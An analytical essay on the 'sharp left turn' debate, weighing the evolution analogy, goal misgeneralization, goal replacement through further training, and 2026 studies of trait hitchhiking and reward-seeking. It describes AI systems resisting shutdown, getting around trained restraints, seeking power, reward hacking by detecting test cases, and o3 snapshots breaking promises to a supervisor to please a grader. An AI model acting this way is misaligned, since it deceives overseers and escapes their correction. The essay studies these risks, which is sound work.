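In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes doubts that an AI's motivation to be obedient or helpful will be robust enough to work in many new situations. An AI that makes its own discoveries will repeatedly think up ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them. Each round can give it new concepts and options, so its motivation has to survive a long series of changes, including many that nobody could describe in advance.

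One of his examples shows how alignment could fail without any change in what the AI likes. People who enjoy beautiful views used to have to climb hills to see them. Now they can also play *Zelda*, a video game with landscapes to explore. Their taste for views hasn't changed, but someone who had only ever watched them climb hills might not have predicted that it would lead them to play a video game. An AI that enjoyed something about helping people could likewise invent a way to get it without helping anyone.

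Optimists have several possible answers. One is that people could take part in every round, telling the AI what they think of the new options whenever it discovers something. Byrnes agrees that people mostly used language models this way in January 2025, when he was writing, but he expects people to build AIs that make discoveries without such help.

The AI might use its inventiveness only on the problems people gave it, and never to find new ways to satisfy its own drives. An AI redesigning a solar-cell factory has no obvious need to rethink why it likes helping. Soares would reply that original research requires the AI to reflect on its aims. Byrnes isn't sure Soares is right. He thinks the answer depends on how the AI got its abilities, and describes this step as neither fine by default nor doomed.

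Developers might also find the AI's own concept of, say, human flourishing and make that its goal directly. This would deal with the ambiguity in training, because they would no longer rely on rewards to pick out the right goal. However, the concept would have to hold up through every later change in the AI's thinking. Byrnes knows of no precedent for that and leans towards pessimism.

*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* is more optimistic about goals surviving. It argues that an AI would protect a sufficiently safe goal from change, but the same difficulty remains. Developers would still have to specify such a goal and instil it before the turn. They would also have to solve "goal translation", working out how a goal applies in an environment unlike the one that first gave it meaning. For example, an AI whose goal was to keep its users' letters private would have to decide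 what counts as a letter once it could predict what those users would write.

The comments under that post show how hard it is to tell whether a goal has survived translation. One reader points out that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment, and would have run the galaxy very badly by modern standards. Another thinks they would have reached conclusions similar to ours with enough time to reflect. A third thinks people then and now mostly differ in their strategies for getting the same things, such as safety and happiness. If people can't agree on whether they share their ancestors' goals, developers could have trouble recognizing a faithful translation even if their AI produced one.

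### Strange motives that hold

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Joe Carlsmith's critique, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the book's central argument is that current training methods will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rated behaviour in training, and that the same drives will lead it to do something catastrophic when it becomes more powerful. The book adds that an AI with many drives is likely to have at least one that is open-ended, which would always give it some use for more matter and energy.

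In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky describes the problem as training that gets parts of an AI's goal roughly right, when the outcome that best satisfies those parts outside training is very different from what developers hoped for. This is goal misgeneralization, and the book relies on it much more clearly than Soares's original post did.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI's motives may well be strange, but he doesn't accept that this is enough for catastrophe. His main comparison is with image classifiers, which process pictures differently from people. Carefully altered images can fool them when they wouldn't fool a person. Classifiers are still reliable enough for many practical uses, including on photographs unlike those they trained on. An AI with strange motives might turn down chances to seize power just as reliably.

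He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to exactly the same behaviour in training. The two concepts must lead to different behaviour in some situations, but the second AI may never meet those situations, and even if it does, the difference may not let it take over the world. Similarly, we can trust two honest people with our money even if they disagree about whether some contrived statement counts as a lie.

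How exact an AI's concept must be depends on what the AI does with it. An AI needs only a rough idea of what cats look like to recognize one in an unfamiliar photograph, but it needs a very exact idea to produce the most catlike image possible, because it will push any error to an extreme. Carlsmith grants that an AI that reshaped the future to fit slightly wrong values would probably produce something worthless to people. But he wants AIs that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, and he thinks this is more like recognizing cats. He has seen arguments that values are fragile in this way, but no comparable argument about corrigibility.

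He also thinks pessimists treat the evidence unevenly, since they count bizarre chatbot behavior as a sign that alignment is hard but don't count good behavior, in the enormous variety of situations users put chatbots in, as a sign that it is easy. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

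Yudkowsky and Soares reply that today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent AI would meet them all the time because it would have many more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. He suggests that developers might be able to increase an AI's intelligence only while it had no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it extensively at that level before giving it more freedom. The remaining change, from safe situations to dangerous ones, could then be fairly small. He accepts that such an AI must be far more reliable than an image classifier, and he is optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate ability.

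Carlsmith is right that "the AI's motives won't generalize perfectly" doesn't imply "the AI will try to take over", so the book needs a further argument. His comparison with classifiers is weaker where the AI has something to gain. Ordinary photographs aren't chosen to fool the classifier, but an AI with a long-term goal would search through possible plans, and the plans that best served its goal might be exactly those that its concept of honesty wrongly allowed. Carlsmith considers this problem one of the main obstacles to corrigibility.

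### How a wrong goal combines with incentives

An unintended goal doesn't have to be dangerous. The CoinRun agent had no use for more computing power, and Gopher's habit of asking a question gave it no reason to resist being switched off. Instrumental incentives alone don't lead to disaster either if the AI's goal includes deferring to its operators. But the combination can, because training gives the AI a goal its developers didn't intend, and instrumental incentives then push it to overcome anything that would prevent it from achieving that goal.

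*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to override an AI as an obstacle for the AI whatever its goal. Developers may specify a goal in terms of human welfare, but the AI can learn a different one, and it then has an incentive to avoid being overridden as it pursues the goal it learned. Neither goal has to be unusual. The software assistant's only goal is to get good ratings, but an audit could lower them and a shutdown would end them. If it was trained not to interfere with audits, it now has a reason to get around that restraint.

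For this to happen, the misfit has to produce a goal long-term enough to make power worth having. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might acquire such a goal by accident, as one drive among many, or that its developers might give it one on purpose because they want it to run projects that last for years. He takes the second possibility more seriously. However, a company that wants an AI to make money for ten years doesn't need one that cares about the next billion years, and the AI might pursue the ten-year plan only because it was instructed to.

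Even a long-term goal might not be enough to make an AI try to take over. In Carlsmith's account, an AI also weighs how content it is with the options its developers allow, how strongly it objects to the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failing. The book's claim that one open-ended drive will suffice makes sense if taking over would involve little effort or risk, but much less sense if the AI would run a serious risk of getting caught.

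Training could also produce the desire for power directly. In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to treat a means as an end. An AI trained on thousands of tasks where more resources always helped might come to seek resources for their own sake. It wouldn't need to work out that they served some further goal, and removing that goal wouldn't stop it.

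An AI's restraints, like its goals, can differ from what its developers intended. Suppose an AI gave great weight to "schmonesty", which resembles honesty but isn't the same. If it found a plan that was schmonest but not honest, it could carry out the plan without violating its restraint. Strengthening the restraint would only make the AI more careful to be schmonest.

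## Which mechanism does the evolution analogy support?

Soares and Yudkowsky both illustrate the sharp left turn with human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies in later generations, so it made our ancestors good at passing on their genes, by having children or by helping their relatives. Biologists call this success inclusive genetic fitness. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to training, fitness to the training objective, and people to the trained AI.

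According to Soares, our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have been pursuing fitness, because they couldn't reason about anything so abstract. The drives were enough because, in their environment, they usually led to surviving offspring. People later became intelligent enough to understand fitness and could have begun to eat and have sex for its sake. Instead they kept the old drives and invented condoms. Soares adds that intelligent people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their love of good meals with a calculation about descendants.

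Later that year, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he offered readers a way to check this on themselves. He imagines someone offering to remove a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery and install a calculation that does its original job better, such as leading the person to settle somewhere safe with plenty of food. If losing the enjoyment would make the person less attractive to mates, the installer would make up the difference. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. He concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because selection would probably have found it already. But people who refuse the offer aren't basing their decision on how many grandchildren they are likely to have.

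### Old drives, new options

Each of the four mechanisms would have shown up differently in people.

| Mechanism | What it would look like in people | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | They go back to the habits of earlier ancestors | They took up behaviour that no ape had shown |
| Instrumental override | They set a restraint aside because it threatens their survival or their plans | Selection had given them no restraint against contraception |
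| Goal misgeneralization | They keep their drives, which now lead to fewer children | This is the case Soares describes |
| Goal replacement | Something installs new drives in place of the old ones | Hunger and sexual desire are still there |

The evolution analogy best supports goal misgeneralization, and Soares uses it that way. He uses evolution to explain why an AI's goals would turn out to be shallow, but he relies on arithmetic and the incentive to survive to explain why its restraints would fail. Contraception lets people satisfy a drive without a consequence they may not want. It may sometimes save a woman's life, but Soares doesn't suggest that people invented it because survival required them to give up a drive.

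### Where the jump in ability came from

The best-known criticism of the analogy is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran that year. Pope makes one argument about human abilities and another about human goals.

The argument about abilities starts from Pope's claim that animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose all of it when they die, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans also use culture to pass on some of what they have learned, so each generation can start where the last one stopped.

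Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so a brain makes over 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. If only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives in culture, over 120,000 updates' worth remains.

The arithmetic is correct, and the conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure of one ten-thousandth, because culture would have to lose all but about one part in a billion of what people learn before genetic change could keep up. The estimate's main weakness is that it counts every update equally, so a brain adjusting to a noise in the street counts as much as a whole generation's differences in survival. Pope thinks a brain's updates are probably more informative, which would widen the gap, but he doesn't measure how informative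 either kind is.

On this account, nearly all the learning during evolution took place in brains whose contents were then lost, and human abilities rose sharply once people found a way to keep some of what they had learned. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than millions of tiny ones that they delete. Pope says that to repeat the human jump, they would have to build a learner whose own objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that created it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company whose owners, "insane space clowns", fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but this gives other manufacturers no evidence about their own cars.

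Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this sets a standard of evidence nobody applies elsewhere. If an example stopped counting whenever its mechanism was understood and didn't carry over exactly, people would have to throw out most historical comparisons. He also argued that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their fitness, a sharp left turn in AI would seem less likely, so the history we do have must make it seem more likely.

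Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence for someone who knows only the outcome, but Pope's claim is about someone who also knows the cause. Once investigators have found the landmines, other manufacturers can learn very little from the explosions, even though the explosions would have worried them the day before. So Pope's argument depends on whether we know why human abilities took off.

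Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, argues that the development of human culture is not well enough understood. Animals have many ways to pass on more than genes, including teaching, imitation, chemical signals and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the cortex respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another animal do so, which should be very useful for imitation. If passing on learning was so valuable, and animals already had ways to do it, it is odd that so much of the benefit went unused until humans evolved.

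Kulveit's point also exposes a gap in the calculation. If apes pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn by imitation, then by the same arithmetic their culture would also outpace their genes by a factor of about 100,000. Yet apes have built nothing like human technology. The speed of cultural learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something else must determine whether the learning builds on itself.

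Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process that ran on human brains and found fire, symbolic language and trade. To illustrate how sudden such a start could be, he imagines a fantasy world where repeating one exact 128-bit string gives an ancestor a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The ancestors might have had plenty of capacity to copy the string long before anyone happened upon it.

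Commenters on his post were divided. One argued against Kulveit that without symbolic language, none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is just the kind of innovation that could arrive suddenly. Another commenter claimed that Neanderthal stone tools hardly changed in half a million years, while our species' technology has kept accelerating. A third sided with Kulveit, arguing that cultural transmission was necessary but not sufficient. This commenter thought that early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately more capable than its rivals, and that farming, which began independently in six places, is a better candidate for the turn. If so, human abilities rose sharply long after culture began, which Pope's explanation doesn't obviously predict.

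Kulveit distrusts strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction, and he doesn't conclude that AI will make a sudden jump. His caution seems right, given how much disagreement there is about the basic history.

Even if Pope is right about culture, his first argument doesn't weaken any of the four mechanisms. It concerns the claim that abilities will generalize far, and especially the claim that they will do so suddenly, which the sharp-left-turn argument doesn't need. Pope allowed in 2023 that AI could still advance quickly, either because AIs contributed to AI research or because they gathered new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz thought both routes looked a lot like culture, since each lets one generation of learners improve the education of the next. Pope expected them to produce a smaller jump than culture did and to leave more room for experiment. He also expected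 most alignment techniques to keep working through that jump.

### Separate training runs

Pope's other argument does bear on goal misgeneralization. The evolution analogy usually says that natural selection trained people in the ancestral environment, and that they then went wrong in the modern one. Pope objects that nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment. Each person's brain learns from birth, guided by rewards such as pleasure and pain, in the surroundings that person grows up in. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two systems that started out much the same and had different training, so the difference between them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its situation changes.

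In the usual version of the analogy, a trained mind keeps its goals, while in Pope's version the genetic recipe for the brain's rewards carries over and each new mind learns its goals afresh. The closest AI equivalent to Pope's version would be developers who reused an old project's reward scheme to train a new model on different data and were surprised by the result, which could be a serious mistake but isn't goal misgeneralization.

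The comparison with training also understates how much control developers have. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out that developers can choose an AI's training data and decide which of its actions to reward. Evolution could do neither. It set up the brain's reward circuits, but it couldn't intervene while a person was learning if those circuits rewarded the wrong behaviour.

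Mowshowitz accepts the description but doesn't find it comforting. If a system's goals depend on the details of its training, then each time developers train a more capable system on new data with new methods, they will have to check its goals again. That is a fair worry, but it concerns new training producing new goals, so it supports a mechanism closer to goal replacement than to an old goal surviving in new conditions.

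The analogy can be somewhat stronger if it compares one person's early and later life. Someone who was already 30 when the contraceptive pill came on sale had formed most of her desires without it. If she then took the pill, the same mind used a new option to satisfy desires it already had. Pope could answer that people never stop learning, so her training wasn't over. But the sharp-left-turn argument is largely about AIs that keep learning too.

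Pope's objection weakens the human case as evidence for goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't undermine the mechanism itself, because the evidence from CoinRun doesn't depend on how anyone describes evolution. In that experiment, researchers trained an agent, moved the coin and watched the same agent run past it.

The human example shows that a system can be clever enough to work out what its training rewarded without coming to want it. Many people understand well what natural selection favours, and it hardly affects what they want. One reader of a later essay on the subject thought this was the main use that the human example still had. The CoinRun agent can't show the same thing, because a sceptic could say that it failed because it was too simple to understand what its designers were rewarding, and that a more intelligent system would understand and comply. Pope's objection doesn't affect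 the point about people, which holds whether ancient and modern people count as one training run or two.

Newer AI systems have also raised the question of whether Pope's three conditions are as outlandish as he suggested. Models now often reason at length before they answer, and a commenter on Pope's essay suggested that very long reasoning on hard problems comes close to an inner learner running unsupervised. Another commenter replied that training can respond to what the model wrote while reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. This commenter added that the model doesn't start from nothing each time, so it keeps whatever it has learned about human values. But they expected the first advantage to disappear, because developers would probably find more efficient forms of reasoning than human language.

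### A designer who comes back later

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to offer detailed lessons. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he replaces evolution in the analogy with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn during their lives and carefully chooses which drives to add, such as pain to keep them from injury and a liking for sweetness to get them to eat sugary food. She tests a few groups in Africa, adjusts the design, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, much of what she finds surprises her.

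The story addresses some of Pope's complaints. Ev is an intelligent designer who chooses her creatures' rewards, as AI developers do, and the learning that matters happens within a lifetime. Byrnes is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would find the next changes even stranger, because people keep making discoveries that give them new options. If so, the trouble would come from open-ended discovery, of which the first appearance of culture was only the beginning.

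But her surprises don't all illustrate the same mechanism. Ice cream and video games are new options that satisfy old drives, like contraception in Soares's version. Byrnes thinks technology tends to satisfy our drives more and more directly, but that so far it has affected our feelings about other people much less, and our strongest values depend on those feelings.

Some people, though, care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. They pick up these concerns from their culture, and Ev couldn't have foreseen them in any detail. The concerns may still grow out of old drives, such as a wish to belong, but to Ev they look like new goals. People also change parts of her design that they dislike. They take Ozempic to reduce their appetite and Adderall to change their attention. An AI that altered its own motives after thinking them over would be doing something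 similar. Goal misgeneralization doesn't cover that case, because it assumes the learned goal stays the same.

Ev's story is therefore a better guide to how an AI might surprise its developers than to which mechanism would be responsible. It also doesn't fully answer the objection about separate training runs, since the people Ev meets in 2025 are not the people she tested. They resemble a society of AIs that trains its own successors more than they resemble a single AI that keeps learning.

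Ev also left her creatures alone for the whole 100,000 years, and Byrnes accepts that closer supervision would make a big difference. He is less persuaded by the argument that developers will be cleverer than she was. Many of her mistakes look obvious in hindsight, and he expects at least some AI developers to be careless about the motives they install.

### Do people serve fitness after all?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, says that humans are one of natural selection's greatest successes, whereas the arguments covered so far assume that they are a failure. There are roughly 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so humans outnumber their closest relatives more than ten-thousandfold. Individuals may use contraception, but Cannell judges success by the species as a whole. He argues that in a real alignment failure, a species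 would have become so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and went extinct. If such failures were common, archaeologists should have found the ruins of cities built by other species, such as elephants.

The missing ruins are weak evidence that intelligent species usually stay aligned. In the comments, Cannell acknowledges that we would also expect to find no ruins if human-level intelligence is rare, or if species that reach it usually move beyond biology altogether, and he thinks the truth is some combination of the two. But in that case there have been hardly any intelligent species, so we can't infer from the record whether they usually stay aligned.

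Critics also reject Cannell's measure of evolutionary success. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to their total number. A gene that gave its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, while making the whole species a little less fertile, would spread even if it eventually drove the species extinct. By this relative measure, a man who could donate sperm but doesn't is passing up an easy gain. Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter, because the fear about AI is that people will get nothing they value, and humans score well above zero on any reasonable measure of fitness.

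Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, defines success even more broadly. She suggests that natural selection favours whatever manages to exist, and that a species that might one day spread to other galaxies is doing astonishingly well by that measure. She doesn't deny that people might wreck their chances, but she finds it striking that crude urges from 200,000 years ago have brought them so far.

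A stronger objection to Grace than the complaints about her definition is that surviving and spreading are useful for almost any goal, so we should expect intelligent creatures to be good at them whatever they want. An AI would probably be good at surviving too, but developers want something much more specific from it, and human success at surviving gives little reason to think they will get it.

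In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala (2023) questions whether fitness was ever the objective. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, but which trait it favours keeps changing. When factories blackened English cities, selection favoured dark moths, and when the air cleared it favoured light ones again. In humans, selection favoured wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them, and most people still want all three. Sotala thinks it would be mildly good news for alignment if an AI kept its trained goals as faithfully as people have kept theirs.

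Sotala also doubts the usual date of the failure. Yudkowsky claims that people stayed aligned with fitness through the invention of farming, and that the connection broke much later in a burst of new technology that included contraception. But Sotala says people have always had ways to limit their families, including neglect and infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have had fewer of them than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Cannell adds that some forms of contraception are at least 5,000 years old. If people were always weighing children against other things, the analogy is a weaker illustration of alignment failing suddenly when new abilities arrive.

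Cannell, Grace and Sotala don't refute goal misgeneralization, and Sotala's evidence for lasting drives even favors it over goal replacement. They do weaken the step from "the AI has an unintended goal" to "the result is a disaster". The human example can't settle how large that step is, because that depends on how much the developers would mind the difference, and nobody can say how much such a difference matters by evolution's objective. If our descendants replaced DNA with some other material, or moved their minds into computers, that would be a triumph under one reading of the objective and a total failure under another, and history so far fits both readings.

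Soares grants that it makes no sense to ask what evolution really wanted, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might regard human wishes as equally incoherent. He also separates two claims that his critics tend to conflate. The first is that people don't try to maximize fitness. Parents' love for their children doesn't contradict this, since most would go on loving a child who somehow no longer had genes. The second is that a future would be bad if AIs cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness. He calls this claim more controversial, and defends it by arguing that small differences between two goals grow when a powerful optimizer pushes them to extremes. Human history so far neither confirms nor refutes this argument about optimization.

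Behaviour may change drastically even if the drives behind it have lasted. A reader of Sotala's essay gave the example of smallpox. For nearly all of history nobody could have tried to eradicate a disease, and then within a few generations people set up international organizations and eradicated smallpox. They acted from old drives, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, though an observer might have concluded that humans had acquired a new one. An AI's behaviour could change just as abruptly while its goals stayed the same, so a sudden change wouldn't by itself be a sign that training had replaced those goals.

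### Does instrumental override need the analogy?

Instrumental override barely depends on the evolution analogy. Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing robot doesn't rely on how humans evolved, so Pope's claims about culture and training runs don't affect it.

People are very good at staying alive and gathering resources, but they are a poor test of whether a mind would work out for itself that these things are useful, because selection gave them a fear of death directly. An AI trained only to play chess might have no such fear, and proponents of the argument have to show that it would avoid shutdown anyway.

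Human history contains a few cases of people getting around an obstacle. According to Sotala, farming societies developed taboos against infanticide, and modern contraception let people have small families without breaking them. This resembles Soares's laboratory AI, which found a route its training hadn't blocked. Similarly, someone who takes Ozempic to live longer is suppressing a drive that interferes with a plan. Neither human case is a close match, because the taboo came from culture rather than natural selection, and nobody installed appetite to keep people under control. Humans never evolved an off switch, so their history can't show how they would have treated one.

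The evolution analogy could matter indirectly. Override is dangerous mainly when the AI has a goal its developers didn't intend, and human evolution is the most famous example of how such a goal can arise. Pope's objections make it a less reliable example, but the game-playing experiments show unintended goals appearing in ordinary training, which is a reason to expect them even without the analogy.

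## Could further training replace an AI's goals?

An AI's goals may be less durable than hunger and sexual desire, which lasted through everything people invented. Developers often make a more capable model by training an existing one further, which changes the same parameters that encode its goals. Goal replacement occurs when the training that adds new abilities also removes a good goal and leaves a different one.

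### Why a better agent might have different goals

The review comment *Sharp Left Turn* gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It begins with a network partway through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scores well on tasks more likely. At this stage the network is a loose collection of procedures and rules of thumb. Perhaps no single part has the goal its developers wanted, but together the parts produce behaviour that roughly serves it.

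Some parts of a network are better than others at pursuing an aim over many steps. They contribute more to high scores, so each update makes the whole network a little more like them. Suppose an assistant that answers customers' complaints has one part that looks up facts, one that detects when a customer is upset, and one that plans how to close cases. Together they serve customers fairly well. If the planning part raises the score most, training will strengthen it, and the assistant may gradually become a system for closing cases rather than serving customers.

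The change could also be abrupt. The reviewer compares it to grokking, in which a network that has long relied on memorized answers switches to a general method. Training might similarly switch from the loose collection to a coherent agent that scores better. The agent would store its goals in a different form, so they need not match the collection's. Training pushes hard towards competence but, on this account, not towards keeping the old goals.

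The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem or understood it well. The step about the old goals is the weakest in the argument. Training changes a network in small steps, so a new agent would probably reuse many of the network's existing concepts, including its idea of what the developers want. Developers can also keep rewarding the old behaviour while they train for ability, so any new goal would have to produce that behaviour too, at least in training. Replacement is most plausible where capability training never tests the behaviour that developers care about. For example, a model might practise thousands of programming problems that never give it a chance to accept or resist shutdown.

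In Soares's laboratory story, an example of instrumental override, the AI still has its training against deception but finds a way around it. If further training has replaced an AI's goals, however, the AI doesn't need to get around its restraints or even think about them. The parts of the network that made it accept shutdown may have lost influence while other parts gained it.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

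Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a precise account of how training can change a model in ways that nobody intended. They show that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, also describes reinforcement learning. The population consists of a model's possible answers instead of animals. Each answer has a probability, and a score *s* for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The model's trait level, *T*, is the average score. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, ω, which is above 1 for answers that become more likely. The trait level then changes by

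Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*].

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if the answers that training made more likely tend to have the trait, whether or not the reward depended on the trait. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and those answers are correct more often than the rest. Training for correctness might multiply the probability of flattering answers by 1.5 and that of the other answers by 0.875. Flattering answers would then rise to 30% of the total, and the covariance would equal that increase, 0.1. The other part of the equation, the transmission term, is the average change in the scores of the answers themselves.

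The researchers first checked this in an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded only quality, and a trait became more common if it tended to occur in high-quality answers and less common if it tended to occur in low-quality ones. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, some of which included another person's suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the researchers measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model during training. The changes closely matched the equation's estimates.

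The equation holds for any update by definition, so the match is better evidence that the researchers can measure these changes than that they can predict them. Developers would still have to find out which traits accompany high reward in their own training.

Goals are also harder to track than flattery. An answer is equally flattering whichever version of a model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero. But a model might admit to a mistake because it cares about honesty and, after more training, make the same admission because graders reward it. The admission may be no more likely than before, in which case the selection term would not reflect the change in the model's goal. If we measured the goal itself, the change would appear in the transmission term. Soubki and colleagues consider that term hard to interpret in language models, and when they studied internal traits they kept it at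 zero by leaving the relevant layers of the network untrained. Their experiments therefore explain how a habit can spread by accident, but not how a new goal could replace an old one without changing the model's behaviour.

A model's dispositions before reinforcement learning also affect what it becomes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict this from the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers. That earlier version gave useful information about later alignment, but reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common a behaviour was. The developers made better predictions when they combined how common a behaviour was at the start with how much the reward favoured it. Their formula for the push that a behaviour gets from each batch of training is

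Δθ = κη · π · *Ā*,

where π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, *Ā* is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in 1% of attempts gets a fiftieth of the push of one that appears in 50%. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first and then faster as it becomes common. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

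This kind of training could therefore spread a new goal only if the goal already appeared in some of the model's behaviour. That gives developers a chance to find it early, but the behaviour might be very rare, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure what makes a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which people have mostly discussed without numbers. The contributors, from the safety organisations Apollo Research and Redwood Research and from OpenAI and Anthropic, tested the framework in several training set-ups. It predicts that training on more varied tasks with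 the same amount of computing power will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

Varied training tasks could favor general strategies over narrow habits. If a model makes 10,000 practice attempts spread evenly across ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind has 1,000 opportunities to earn reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, that habit has only ten. A strategy that helps with every kind has 10,000 opportunities in both cases.

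*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires developers to multiply the variety by roughly the same factor. A reader pointed out that this works only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. The reader also thought that reasoning about reward might improve faster, since a model that thinks about what earns reward may be more likely to discover effective ways to get it.

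This complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, which is to train on more varied tasks. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped because an agent that had learned to run right then missed the coin and lost reward. An AI that works out what the grader will reward wouldn't lose reward when the tasks changed, because it would work this out again for each task. More variety could therefore remove crude substitutes for the intended goal, such as running right, but leave the goal of satisfying the grader.

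Trying to do what the developers intended works across many tasks, just as reward-seeking does, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking. The two strategies earn different rewards where the grader makes mistakes. If a grader passes a program that only appears to work, a reward-seeking model can benefit from the mistake, while a model whose goal is a working program will put effort into repairs that earn no extra reward. The quality of the graders may therefore matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

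### Siding with the grader

Models already exploit such mistakes. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the broader tendency behind it, reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model keeps track of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Developers often can't distinguish reward-seeking from a wish to do what they intended just by observing the model, since both usually earn the same reward.

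Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believed each of them preferred. They generated thousands of fictional style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred one way of writing code, such as using double quotation marks, and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote. If each copy used the style it believed the grader liked, the model was siding with the grader.

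The documents had to bring the grader into conflict with someone else because, in early trials with a single authority, models generalized that authority's preferences to the others. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified each model's target on short Python tasks.

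They then applied the method to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership, the snapshots differed much less, so it's unlikely that later snapshots were just more influenced by documents in general.

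Another test, this one of honesty, made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. After reading documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time, so it was clearly able to be honest. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing between the promise and the reward.

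Rewarding a model for cheating strengthens its tendency to cheat. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points, compared with 86 in a version trained to reward-hack. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on reward hacking makes models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. A partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model can then exploit the grader without learning to disregard what people ask of it, although what it learns can still generalize badly.

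The o3 results are the closest thing here to direct evidence for goal replacement, because they track one model through training and show its behaviour becoming more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. However, the run included no safety training, so there may have been no firmly established good goal to replace. The sensitivity could also have grown either because the model wants reward more or because it has become better at applying what it knows. Nor does the measure distinguish between a model that pleases the grader for the sake of reward and one that does so to achieve some other aim.

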